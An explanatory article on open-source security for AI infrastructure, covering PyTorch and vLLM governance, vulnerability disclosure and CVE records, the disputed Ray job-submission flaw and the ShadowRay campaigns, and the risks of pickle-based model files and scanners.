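# Open-source security for AI systems: vulnerability handling, software supply chains and confidential computing

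## How machine-learning software is built, governed and patched

Open-source software has published source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Most AI systems run on it. A laboratory that trains language models and a clinic that only runs one will often install the same free packages, so a flaw in one package affects both. Open-source security for AI involves finding and repairing such flaws, checking that packages and model files are genuine, and, in some newer designs, hiding data from the people who run the machine. Machine-learning projects have mostly borrowed conventions developed for operating systems and browsers, which do not always suit machine learning.

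### The layers under one request

A clinic might run a language model on its own server so that patients' letters stay in the building. When a clerk pastes a letter into the application's web page and asks for a summary, the application adds instructions and passes the text to a gateway, a program such as LiteLLM that checks the caller's key, counts usage and picks the model. The gateway forwards the request to an inference engine, the software that loads a trained model and runs it to answer requests.

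The engine, vLLM for example, converts the text to numbers, groups the request with others and runs the model's arithmetic through PyTorch, a library for computing with neural networks. PyTorch passes the arithmetic to the chip maker's libraries and driver, which run it on a graphics processor (GPU). The answer returns by the same route. The engine reads the model file from disk when it starts, before it handles any requests. This file holds the weights, the numbers that training produced.

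According to the PyTorch Foundation, vLLM relies on PyTorch as a single interface to processors from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon. The clinic can therefore change hardware without replacing vLLM, but a flaw in PyTorch may affect vLLM installations on all of these processors.

| Layer | Usually open source? | Who can publish a release |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Often not | The clinic or its supplier |
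| Gateway | Often | The holders of the project's upload rights, frequently one company's staff |
| Inference engine | Yes, in the case of vLLM and llama.cpp | The project's maintainers |
| PyTorch | Yes | The few maintainers who hold the upload credentials |
| Model file | Weights often free to download, training data seldom | The model's developer, though anyone with an account on a model-sharing site can post a copy or an altered version |
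| Drivers and GPU libraries | Partly | The chip maker |
| Hardware and firmware | Rarely | The chip maker |

The clinic controls the top row and the settings in the other rows. Otherwise, it depends on release decisions made by people outside the clinic.

### Who decides what goes into the code

Anyone may propose a change to an open-source project, but only its maintainers, a much smaller group, have the authority to accept changes and publish releases. Projects divide that authority differently, and PyTorch uses a hierarchy. Contributors file issues and submit code, module maintainers each look after one part, core maintainers oversee the module maintainers, and a lead core maintainer decides anything left unresolved. According to PyTorch's list of maintainers (PyTorch, 2026), the lead in June 2026 was Alban Desmaison, who was also one of five active maintainers of the build and test systems.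 For some modules, including sparse tensors and Fourier transforms, only emeritus maintainers are listed. Core maintainers still oversee that code, but a security report about it may have to wait while someone relearns it.

Under vLLM's *Governance Process*, twelve project leads meet weekly, write the quarterly roadmap and define the release strategy. Five of them, the lead maintainers, decide when the twelve cannot agree. A change needs approval from at least one committer, a contributor with the right to merge code. However, lead maintainers may merge trivial changes or urgent fixes directly, and may override automated tests when the failure is unrelated to the change. Direct merging is useful for urgent security fixes, but as written, the rule also lets any of five accounts add code to the engine without review by a second person.

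Many maintainers work on the software as employees of companies that depend on it. vLLM grants committer status to individuals, not their employers, so a committer who changes jobs should keep it. This limits an employer's formal control over the project, but the employer still decides how a maintainer spends the working week.

Foundations exist partly to keep one company from owning a project that its competitors also need. PyTorch began at Meta, which moved it in 2022 to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. In *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022), Meta said that a clear separation of business and technical governance was a priority and promised that the move would not change the code or the way developers worked on it. The foundation has since taken in other projects. vLLM was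 one of the first two, and Ray, which spreads AI work over many machines, joined in October 2025 (Linux Foundation, *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray*, 2025). Hosted projects like these adopt the PyTorch Foundation's governance model and receive operational support, while its "ecosystem" projects govern themselves. Hosting does not certify that a project's code is secure.

PyTorch carries a BSD-style licence and vLLM the Apache License 2.0. Both licences provide the software "as is", without warranty, and limit the developers' liability. If a clinic loses data through a flaw in vLLM, it will usually have no claim under the licence against the developers, and nobody has to fix the flaw by a particular date. Organisations that want a guaranteed deadline for fixes have to buy that commitment from a vendor.

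By custom, a project should provide an address for reporting flaws. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) advises maintainers to publish a security policy, typically in a file named SECURITY.md, that explains how to report a flaw and how the project handles reports. It also recommends a threat model, which describes how the maintainers expect people to use the software and which configurations they forbid or do not worry about.

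PyTorch's *Security Policy*, in the version that came with release 2.6.0, directs reporters to a private form on GitHub and has a section on secure use, covering topics that the maintainers do not count as vulnerabilities. One is running an untrusted model, which is excluded because PyTorch models are programs. Another is the set of features for dividing work among several machines. These accept connections from anywhere, send messages without encryption and execute whatever work arrives, so anybody who can reach the network can run code with the PyTorch user's privileges. The maintainers say nobody should expose these features to an untrusted network. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* is organized similarly, covering untrusted models, untrusted networks and machines that several customers share before it gives instructions for reporting.

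### From private report to patched machine

The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has helped researchers and software makers handle reported flaws since 1988. The center's 2017 guide, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. Programming mistakes, design decisions and settings can all create vulnerabilities. A bug that crashes the clinic's engine on a very long letter is a vulnerability if any stranger on the internet can trigger it at will, because the clinic has at least an implicit policy that strangers may not shut down its server.

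The definition applies both to a product, such as vLLM, and to an instance, meaning one particular installation. Either can be vulnerable without the other. A careless administrator can make an installation of a sound product vulnerable, and a flawed product may be harmless on a server where the affected feature is off.

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of reporting a product's vulnerability privately so that a fix can be ready when the details are published. Suppose a researcher discovers that a single malformed request makes an inference engine run commands of her choosing. She reports this through the maintainers' private channel and attaches a small program that demonstrates the attack. The maintainers try to reproduce it, which requires the same version and settings and, for some AI code, the same kind of GPU. If the report is valid, they acknowledge it, estimate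 how long a fix will take and agree with her on a publication date.

Until that date the report is under embargo, and everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it private. The researcher may test the patch. Towards the end, the researcher and the maintainers exchange drafts of their advisories, the public notices that describe the flaw and the fix. One of the two sides also obtains a CVE identifier, a standard number for referring to the flaw. The maintainers may also share the patch in confidence with companies that build on their software. On the agreed day they publish the fix and the advisories, and the CVE record normally follows soon after. If the maintainers never reply, or dispute the finding, the researcher can ask a coordinator such as CERT to step in.

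An embargo depends on nobody leaking the flaw or finding it independently before it is disclosed. The CERT Coordination Center warns that a leak becomes more likely as the number of parties and the length of the embargo grow, and it treats signs of real attacks as a strong reason to publish sooner. Open-source code repositories are public, so a fix that maintainers merge before the announcement can also reveal the flaw to a careful reader. Independent discovery has become more common now that many people use the same AI tools to examine the same code.

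Linux distributions, cloud providers and product makers often ship their own copies of a library, and each has to adopt a published fix before its users can install it. A serious PyTorch flaw, CVE-2025-32434, illustrates the delays. In versions up to 2.5.1, a hostile model file could run commands on the machine that loaded it, even when the user had switched on the restricted loading mode. PyTorch released the corrected version, 2.6.0, at the end of January 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in an open database of flaws in open-source packages, was published on 18 April. It links to a December 2025 notice from the team that supports older releases of Debian, a Linux distribution. Users who upgraded at once were therefore protected about eleven weeks before the entry was published, while those who relied on Debian's older packages seem to have waited until the end of the year.

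### Records, scores and lists

The same PyTorch flaw is listed as GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6 in GitHub's database and PYSEC-2025-41 in the Python community's, as OSV's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025) shows. Its Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number, CVE-2025-32434, links the two entries. A CVE record is the public entry that gives a vulnerability its common identifier and names at least one product that it affects or may affect. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation that may assign these identifiers within a stated scope. GitHub was the CNA for CVE-2025-32434.

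Many CNAs are software makers that number the flaws in their own products, which appears to give them a chance to hide those flaws. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, limit that chance. The CNA with the most appropriate scope has the first right to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body in the programme must decide for itself whether a vulnerability exists and, if it does, direct another CNA to assign the number. Once a CNA has made a number public, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72.

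The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is separate from the records that identify flaws, turns a short list of a flaw's technical properties into a severity score from 0 to 10. The vector for the PyTorch flaw, reproduced in CERT.dk's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, describes an attack that works over a network, with low complexity, no prior privileges and no user action, and with high impact on the machine's confidentiality, integrity and availability. These properties give a score of 9.3, which is in the "critical" band. The entry for user action is debatable, because a service can load customers' models automatically, but a researcher at a workstation has to choose to load the file. More generally, Aniszczyk and colleagues argue that no outsider can determine an organisation's risk, because outsiders do not know how it has deployed the software or what sits next to it.

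For years many organisations relied on the US National Vulnerability Database for a second assessment of vulnerabilities. Its staff aimed to analyse every CVE record and add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the database, reported that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that even a record year of nearly 42,000 analysed entries left a backlog (NIST, 2026). Since 15 April 2026 the agency has prioritised flaws with known exploitation, flaws in software that federal agencies use, and flaws in software that a presidential order classes as critical (SecurityWeek, 2026). Other records still appear in the database, but without immediate analysis. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own score where the CNA has supplied one. For a machine-learning library outside the three priority groups, the clinic may have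 only the CNA's severity assessment, and the CNA may be the library's own maker.

The group with known exploitation comes from the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. CISA added Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library, in December 2021. A KEV entry is evidence that a flaw has been exploited, whereas many flaws with high CVSS scores are never attacked. Absence from the catalog is weaker evidence that a flaw has not been exploited, because CISA can list a flaw only after someone discovers an attack that used it.

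None of this helps an organisation that does not know what software it runs. The clinic may never have chosen to install PyTorch, which came with the engine. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, including the components inside other components. With one, the clinic can search for PyTorch, find version 2.5.1 and conclude that CVE-2025-32434 concerns it. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with 17 partner organisations, adds several fields to the 2021 baseline, including each component's licence and its hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. The updated baseline also covers AI software, though the agencies acknowledge that AI systems may need further elements, and CISA and its G7 partners issued separate guidance on those in May 2026. The document creates no legal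 duty, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

### Three questions

These processes work best when everyone agrees that there is a flaw, that someone introduced it by accident and that the attacker is an outsider. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a different question arises.

Whether a behavior counts as a vulnerability depends on a security policy, often written by the same people who wrote the code. For example, a GitLab advisory about PyTorch's remote-call feature unpacking incoming data without checking it has been withdrawn on the ground that it describes known functionality. Under the CVE Program's rules, CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but may make an exception for defaults that are widely known and consistently documented. CNAs should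 agree when a supplier finds that a vulnerability exists, but this rule does not cover findings that none exists. A CNA that cannot decide should assign a number anyway, and anyone who objects can open a dispute, which may lead to a "disputed" tag on the record. Ray's developers and its critics had a similar disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability.

With AI, it can be hard to say whose security policy applies or who could fix a problem. The CERT Coordination Center published a note warning that gradient descent, a very common training method, leaves classifiers open to inputs altered to make them give wrong answers. It had no obvious vendor to contact, because the method's inventors had deployed nothing and the companies that had deployed it were impossible to list. A model that gives bad advice fits the definition of a vulnerability even less well, because it may not violate any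 security policy.

A poisoned package can work as its author intended, so there may be no bug to fix. The CVE rules forbid CNAs to assign CVE identifiers to general-purpose malicious code, but allow them to do so for a legitimate product that someone has made malicious. A hash can show that a user's copy matches the published file, but not that the file is genuine, because an attacker may have published it from a maintainer's account.

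PyTorch gives write access to regular contributors fairly freely, because its tests need scarce GPU machines and manually approving each outsider's test run is slow. To compensate, its maintainers build each release from scratch, without cached parts, on cloud machines that exist only for that build. They also keep the upload credentials out of the repository's secret storage, so a person has to publish each release by hand. These are sensible precautions against a stolen contributor account, but they would do less against a corrupted build tool or one of the few people who can publish a release.

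An administrator with full control of an ordinary server can read its memory, even if every package is genuine and fully patched. Encryption protects the clerk's letter on its way to the server, but the engine has to work on readable text. The clinic avoids the problem by operating its own server. If it rented one, it would have to either trust the provider or use a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated region of memory designed to prevent the operator from reading or altering it. With a trusted execution environment, the clinic would also obtain signed evidence from the hardware showing which software is running inside.

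Someone with physical access to the server might still attack the chip or its memory directly. Under the CVE Program's rules, such an attack should not count as a vulnerability unless the product has a specific security feature, supported claim or policy that defends against it. Whether a successful attack counts as a flaw in the chip therefore depends partly on what the chip maker has promised.

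## Ray: a vulnerability its makers did not accept as one

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads machine-learning work over many computers. A programmer writes ordinary Python, and Ray divides the work, sends the pieces to free machines and collects the results. According to the Linux Foundation, the same program can move from a single machine to thousands. A hospital group that trains a model on scans from many sites might need that scale. Anyscale, which develops Ray, also sells a hosted version. *Ray is Joining The PyTorch Foundation* (Nishihara, Moritz and Stoica, 2025) lists xAI, Netflix and JPMorgan among Ray's users.

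A group of computers running Ray together is called a cluster. One of them, the head node, assigns work to the others and provides a web dashboard and a job submission interface, through which users send commands or scripts for the cluster to run. Ray cannot reject code for being unfamiliar, because every new job contains code it has not seen before. The security of a cluster therefore depends on who can submit a job, and for years the open-source version did not check who was submitting one. Anyone who could reach the head node over the network could run any program on the cluster, with whatever access the cluster had to data, passwords and cloud accounts.

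### The report and the reply

According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*, researchers at the security firm Bishop Fox discovered the missing check in August 2023. MITRE, a US non-profit that helps run the CVE Program, assigned the CVE number and published the record on 28 November. Two days later, Anyscale announced in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that developers had fixed four of the five reported problems. They had not fixed CVE-2023-48022 because the company did not consider it a vulnerability or even a bug.

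Ray's core purpose is to run arbitrary code on remote machines, so Anyscale draws the security boundary around the whole cluster and tells operators to keep untrusted machines out. On this view, even the four fixed problems were bugs, not vulnerabilities. One of them let a malformed web address make the dashboard run code. But anybody able to send that address could also have run the same code through the dashboard's intended features, so the bug gave an attacker no extra privilege.

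The company had considered adding authentication but decided not to, fearing that users would rely on it too much and neglect the security of the network around the cluster. It conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a future release as a second line of defence.

MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) describes a remote attacker running code through the job interface, then gives the vendor's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray is not intended for use outside a strictly controlled network. The record is tagged "disputed", which marks the finding as contested without settling who is right.

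### ShadowRay

Attackers were already using the open interface by then. The security firm Oligo disclosed a campaign against Ray clusters on 26 March 2024 and named it ShadowRay, according to the R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, dates the first activity to September 2023, about two months before the CVE record appeared. It lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors affected.

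Oligo reported that attackers ran cryptocurrency miners on the clusters and stole secrets and data from live AI work. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) relays a press account that database credentials, password hashes, and tokens for Stripe payment accounts and Slack workspaces were also exposed. That account mostly describes what an intruder could have done with these, such as draining a payment account, and is weaker evidence that anyone did so. Most of the published detail seems to come from Oligo's investigation.

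*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), Oligo's report on a second campaign, describes different attackers using the same interface. They mined cryptocurrency, searched for cloud credentials and used Ray's scheduling to reach every machine in a cluster. They also shut down miners that other groups had installed. GitLab removed the account that distributed their software on 5 November 2025, but the attackers moved to GitHub within days. The researchers suspect that a language model wrote some of the attack code because of its comments and structure, which are suggestive but not proof. They think the operation may have started in September 2024.

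The number of machines open to such attacks is much less clear. Using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, Lumelsky and Elbaz report "over 200,000" exposed Ray servers in one place and more than 230,000 in another. They compare this with "a few thousand" at the time of the first campaign, but a caption in the same report gives the increase as tenfold, which would imply about 20,000 earlier. Censys, which also scans the internet, found only 315 exposed dashboards two days after Oligo's first disclosure. The two firms may have used different criteria to identify Ray. Censys gave its search query only to customers, so outsiders cannot easily reconcile the numbers.

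None of these figures is a count of victims. Some of the servers in the 2025 total were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz do not say how many, or what share of the other servers attackers had broken into. Censys could not determine which versions of Ray its 315 hosts were running. It saw a login page on 77% of them, which probably came from a protective proxy or other software on the same machine, since Ray had no login page of its own. The scans also miss clusters that are closed to the internet but open to everyone on a large office network. The rise in exposed servers is more credible than its reported size. Nishihara and colleagues report that downloads of Ray grew nearly tenfold in the year to October 2025, so the number of exposed servers would probably have grown even if operators had become no more careless.

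### A flaw with no fixed version

Patch teams work largely by version number. A scanner compares the versions of the packages on a machine with databases of known flaws and names the release that fixes each flaw it finds. CVE-2023-48022 had no such release, so the useful response was to check who could reach the Ray cluster, which a list of packages does not show.

The vulnerability's record was public from the start, and each scanner's maker decides whether to report disputed entries. VentureBeat was therefore too sweeping when it reported in 2024 that disputed flaws do not appear in scans, which it gave as the reason for the name ShadowRay. Techzine wrote more cautiously that many scans would not recognise a flaw that the developer did not accept as one.

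Public databases disagreed about which versions to flag. MITRE's description names only 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, although later releases behaved the same way. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), generated from that record, carries the dispute flag. OSV also republishes GitHub's entry, *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), which rates the flaw critical, counts every release up to 2.49.2 as affected and lists no fixed version. GitHub did not review that entry until 30 September 2025, 22 months after it appeared. In May 2026, GitLab was still telling users of its scanner, in *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), that no solution was available, although Ray had offered optional authentication for six months.

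The cut-off at 2.49.2 can mislead a patch team more seriously. That was probably the newest release when GitHub reviewed the entry, and later releases kept the unsafe default. According to pepy.tech's *ray*, the most downloaded release in the quarter to October 2026 was 2.56.1. A team that upgraded from 2.49.2 to 2.56.1 would no longer see the warning for CVE-2023-48022, but strangers could still submit jobs unless someone had turned on authentication.

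Descriptions of the cause are unreliable too. MITRE left the field for the type of weakness empty, and CISA filled it with "server-side request forgery", in which an attacker tricks a server into sending requests for them. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-48022* attributes the flaw to insufficient input validation. Neither description fits well. A hostile job can be well formed, so stricter validation would not have kept it out.

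CISA's assessment of urgency seems out of date. The agency adds data to CVE records for SSVC, a decision tree that prioritizes action based on exploitation, impact and mission. Its entry for this flaw dates from 29 March 2024, three days after Oligo's disclosure, and lists exploitation as "poc", meaning there is a public demonstration but no confirmed attacks. In May 2026 the entry was unchanged, and the record contained no sign of a listing in the KEV catalog. By August 2026, CISA had listed a different Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, which Anyscale says researchers had reported privately and Ray's developers had fixed. One plausible reason for the difference is that users could install a fixed version for the second flaw. A team that ranks its work by the KEV catalog would have handled the accepted flaw first and might never have reached the disputed one.

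### Authentication arrives, switched off

In November 2025, a month after Ray joined the PyTorch Foundation, Anyscale delivered the authentication it had promised in 2023. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) described authentication as a missing layer in Ray's security. Since release 2.52.0, an operator can give a cluster a token, a secret string that every machine and user must send with each request. Ray drops requests that lack it. Anyscale made its promise two years before Ray joined the foundation, so there is little reason to credit the foundation with the change.

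The feature was off by default, although Saglam described it as "opt-out", which would mean it was on by default. Ray's *Token Authentication*, a design document, still listed the default as "disabled" in May 2026.

On 26 November 2025 VulnCheck, a security company that is also a CNA, issued CVE-2025-34351 for this default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* credits the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh and gives a severity score of 9.3. Six days later VulnCheck withdrew the number at MITRE's request. According to the notice in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the assignment did not identify a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model, and it conflicted with CVE-2023-48022.

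Duplication alone would have justified the withdrawal. The other reason goes much further, because it lets the vendor decide whether a flaw exists by stating what the product protects. It also seems inconsistent with the older record, which covers the same behaviour and remains published as disputed. The CVE Program's exception for well-documented insecure defaults would still permit the withdrawal. Not all other databases followed. OSV's *Ray's New Token Authentication is Disabled By Default* (2025), taken from GitHub, was still rated critical in February 2026, two months after the withdrawal.

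Ray's developers began to change the default with release 2.59.0, on 2 October 2026. The table combines Ray's documentation with the version range in GitHub's entry.

| Ray release | Authentication | Does GitHub's entry for CVE-2023-48022 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.49.2 | None built in | Yes |
| After 2.49.2, before 2.52.0 | None built in | No |
| From 2.52.0, before 2.59 | Available, off by default | No |
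| 2.59 | On by default for local clusters only | No |
| From 2.61 | On for every cluster unless the operator disables it | No |

The change in 2.59 mostly protects a programmer working on one machine. When a script starts a local cluster, Ray creates a token automatically. When an operator starts a head node by hand, Ray enables authentication only if a token already exists on that machine. Otherwise it logs a warning and starts the cluster without authentication, which is what the ShadowRay attackers looked for. From 2.61, the head node will not start without a token, according to the development version of Ray's documentation. Older releases will remain in use for some time, and MITRE's record, last updated in December 2025, mentions authentication only as an option for customers.

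Ray's tokens do not expire, Ray stores them in plain text, and anyone listening on an unencrypted connection can copy them. These limits support part of Anyscale's original concern. The developers still tell users not to expose a cluster directly to the internet without encryption.

### Documented defaults and foreseeable use

The CERT Coordination Center distinguishes between a product and an instance, which clarifies part of the argument. A hospital group that leaves its head node open to the internet has a vulnerable instance, because its policy, at least implicitly, is that strangers may not run programs on its machines. Anyscale does not deny this and calls such clusters misconfigured. The dispute is about whether Ray, the product, is also vulnerable.

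Oligo's own evidence partly supports Anyscale. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that the attackers used Ray's features as designed, and that the behaviour is safe in a trusted environment closed to the internet. PyTorch's maintainers exclude unauthenticated networking features from their security policy for similar reasons. If every documented limit of this kind received a CVE number, patch teams would get many alerts that they could not resolve with a patch.

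Anyscale's point about privileges holds only for people the operator meant to let in. Someone who finds an open port by scanning the internet has not been given any privilege, and treating access to the port as permission assumes what is in dispute. The company's fear of a false sense of security is reasonable, but Anyscale had authentication enabled on its own hosted clusters while the open-source version had none. The two cases differ because a hosted service has to be reachable from outside. Still, the company evidently thought authentication was worth having where it was responsible for the result.

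The problem also became easier for the developers to foresee. In November 2023 they could regard an exposed cluster as a mistake they had warned against, but after March 2024 they had reports that many users were making it. They responded with a tool that tests whether a cluster's ports are reachable from outside, and included a command for it in release 2.11. Anyscale acknowledged that a clean result does not guarantee that every port is closed, and that a warning does not prove that Ray is the program listening. A bigger limitation is that somebody has to run the tool, and an operator who has never read the security documentation is unlikely to know it exists.

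The case for waiting is compatibility. Once authentication is on, every machine in a cluster needs the same token, and an upgrade can stop a working system if nobody has distributed it. That justifies notice and a gradual change for large clusters, but it is a much weaker explanation for the delay on a single machine, where Ray can create the token itself. Users also don't have to secure the network entirely by themselves. Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform provides the controlled network that Ray's documentation calls for by default, though this doesn't protect people who install Ray directly.

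On balance, the documentation made it fair not to expect a conventional patch in 2023, but it didn't justify leaving authentication off by default for almost three more years. Some operators will have good reason to run without authentication, for instance on an isolated research network. They still can from version 2.61, but they have to disable authentication on every machine, and the head node then logs a warning that anyone who can reach its ports can run code on the cluster.

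## PyTorch model files: checking a model before it is loaded

Ray is designed to run code that users send it. Loading a model file can also run code, which the person loading it may not expect because the file looks more like passive data.

Suppose the clinic wants to remove people's names from old letters before researchers use them. It needs a small model that finds names in text, and a staff member will probably look for one on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. Anyone can publish a model there. Nvidia put the total at over 3 million in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*. Each model is stored in a repository, a folder that holds the weights, some settings and often a few Python scripts. The clinic downloads the folder, and its software reads the weights into memory.

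### Why a pickle file can run code

PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's built-in format for saved objects. A Python program keeps a model's weights inside objects that have names, settings and links to other objects, so pickle stores instructions for rebuilding those objects, not only the numbers. When somebody loads the file, a small interpreter inside Python follows the instructions one at a time.

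Most of these instructions do harmless things, such as creating a number or starting a list. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies three types that matter for security. Import instructions fetch a function or class by name from the Python libraries on the machine. Invocation instructions run it with values taken from the file, and alteration instructions change existing objects. Ordinary models need these too. To rebuild an array of weights, for example, the interpreter fetches a library's array-building function and calls it with the stored shape and numbers.

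Whoever made the file chose the function, and pickle places few limits on that choice. A malicious file can name a function that runs operating-system commands. That function runs while the file is loading, before the clinic has given the model any letters, and it has all the permissions of the account that loaded the file. The model may work normally afterwards, so the user may not notice anything wrong.

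*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that pickle's designers meant files to be able to run code when loaded, and that programmers have known about the danger since at least 2011. The paper cites malicious models on Hugging Face that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of the machine, and says almost all malicious models there use pickle. Because loading a model can run code, PyTorch's maintainers tell users to treat an untrusted model as a program. Some AI software also sends pickle data between servers, which creates a similar risk without any model file.

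### How many models still use it

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and inferred the model formats from the file extensions. About 44.9% contained at least one pickle model. Users downloaded the repositories with pickle models 2.1 billion times a month, but roughly 1.7 billion of those downloads were of repositories that also offered a safer format, and Hugging Face's figures do not show which files users loaded. The 400 million or so monthly downloads of repositories with only pickle models are a better guide to how many people had no safer alternative.

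Qin and colleagues looked only at new repositories, the 10,023 that were created between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026 and had more than 1,000 monthly downloads. They found 10,125 files whose extensions suggested pickle, and accepted 8,859 as pickle because Hugging Face's scanner had returned a valid result for them. They checked the rest themselves, for instance by loading PyTorch files in an isolated container, and ruled out 580 that did not need pickle. That left 9,544 pickle files in 929 repositories, or 9.3% of the repositories studied.

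The two figures for pickle's share, 44.9% and then 9.3% about a year later, are not directly comparable, because the first includes models of every age and the second includes only those published since July 2025. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate of 80% for 2023, which may cover yet another set of models. The most likely explanation is that most new publishers have moved to safer formats while popular older models keep pickle in use. Some new models that use pickle are popular too, and one of OpenAI's pickle files had 7.2 million monthly downloads. A clinic that refused all pickle files would lose access to relatively few recent models but many older ones.

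### Scanners

A model scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and reports which functions the file would import. Hugging Face runs several scanners and shows the results on its website. Some scanners use a denylist of functions known to be dangerous, while others use an allowlist of functions known to be safe and flag everything else. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two.

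These checks all rely mainly on a function's name, which is often poor evidence of what the function is for. For example, a general-purpose Python function that looks up part of an object can help rebuild an image-recognition model, but it can also be one step in an attack. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on a collection made up mostly of harmless models that people had published.

| Scanner | Main method | Files it managed to scan | Harmless scanned files it flagged |
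|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | Both | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Fickling flagged nearly every file, so its warnings carry almost no information here. PickleScan's warnings are hard to act on. Of the 8,859 files with results on Hugging Face, about a third were labelled "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues count all 21 as harmless. They sampled popular repositories, where a malicious model is unlikely to stay up for long, so the "unsafe" label may be more reliable on obscure uploads. But staff who see a warning on about every third file will probably stop reading the warnings.

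Scanners can also miss hostile models, and Kellas and colleagues built two that got past two leading scanners. One used dangerous functions that were not on the denylists, and the other reached forbidden functions indirectly. Packaging can also hide malicious code. PyTorch can find pickle data inside several kinds of archive, so a scanner that searches fewer places will miss instructions that PyTorch would later follow. In Qin and colleagues' test, none of the three scanners managed to scan the models of this type. A failed scan is mainly dangerous when the user doesn't notice the failure and takes the absence of a warning as a pass.

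Qin and colleagues also found a way for a file to disguise the function it will call. ModelScan scanned all the examples but flagged none, PickleScan flagged them all, and Fickling could not process them. The researchers' scanner, DITTO, imitates the interpreter step by step without running the risky functions, then assesses how the file would use each one. It caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. At that rate, scanning the 9,544 pickle files in their survey would produce about 67 false alarms, compared with about 2,400 for PickleScan.

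That would be a large improvement, although DITTO's developers also assembled the benchmark and included the attack they had discovered. Even with 92 out of 92 detected, the true miss rate could still be about 3%, and attackers can test new files against any public scanner. A clean result from even a very good scanner means only that it detected nothing dangerous in the parts of the file it read.

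### Restricted loading and the flaw that defeated it

PyTorch's restricted loading mode, `weights_only`, checks a model file while loading it. Its interpreter allows only a short list of functions for rebuilding weights and stops if the file refers to any other. Because the mode is part of the loader, it doesn't need to predict how PyTorch will unpack the file. PyTorch introduced it in version 1.13 and made it the default in 2.6.

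The main drawback of the default allowlist is that it blocks some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular pickle-only repositories, and 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model that the allowlist would reject. Users downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Users can add functions to the list, but they then have to work out which ones are safe.

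A library can turn restricted mode off for its users. Flair, a library for processing text, does this so that its own models will load. One of these models finds names in English text, which is what the clinic needs, and has over a million downloads. Hugging Face's scanner flags it. Kellas and colleagues concluded that the model was harmless, but only after reviewing its operations by hand and reading flair's source code. The clinic is unlikely to have anyone who could do the same.

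PickleBall is a more flexible loader that analyses a library's source code to work out which functions its models should need, then permits only those. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models, blocked all 84 malicious ones, and increased loading time by about 2.6%. Of the 51 harmless models it rejected, 36 belonged to one family of image-recognition models. An attacker could still try to do damage by combining permitted functions, which is harder than naming a dangerous one.

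CVE-2025-32434, which PyTorch fixed in version 2.6.0, let a malicious file bypass this restriction. Ji'an Zhou, who discovered the flaw, pointed out in GitHub's advisory that PyTorch's documentation treated the restricted mode as safe, so people who knew that ordinary loading was dangerous relied on it for protection.

The advisory lists every release back to 1.0.0 as affected, although the restricted mode did not exist before 1.13.

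There is little sign that attackers used the flaw. In May 2026, OpenCVE, a site that tracks CVE records, showed that the flaw was not in the KEV catalog and that EPSS estimated a 1.2% chance of attackers exploiting it in the next 30 days. But an attack on one researcher's workstation could easily go unreported.

The restricted mode is still worth having. An attacker who could otherwise use a documented feature of pickle needs a new bug in PyTorch, which the maintainers can fix.

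### Safetensors, and the files next to it

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 to remove the instructions. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, and the numbers come after it. To load the file, a program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no way to request a function call, so a hostile author cannot include a command for the loader to run.

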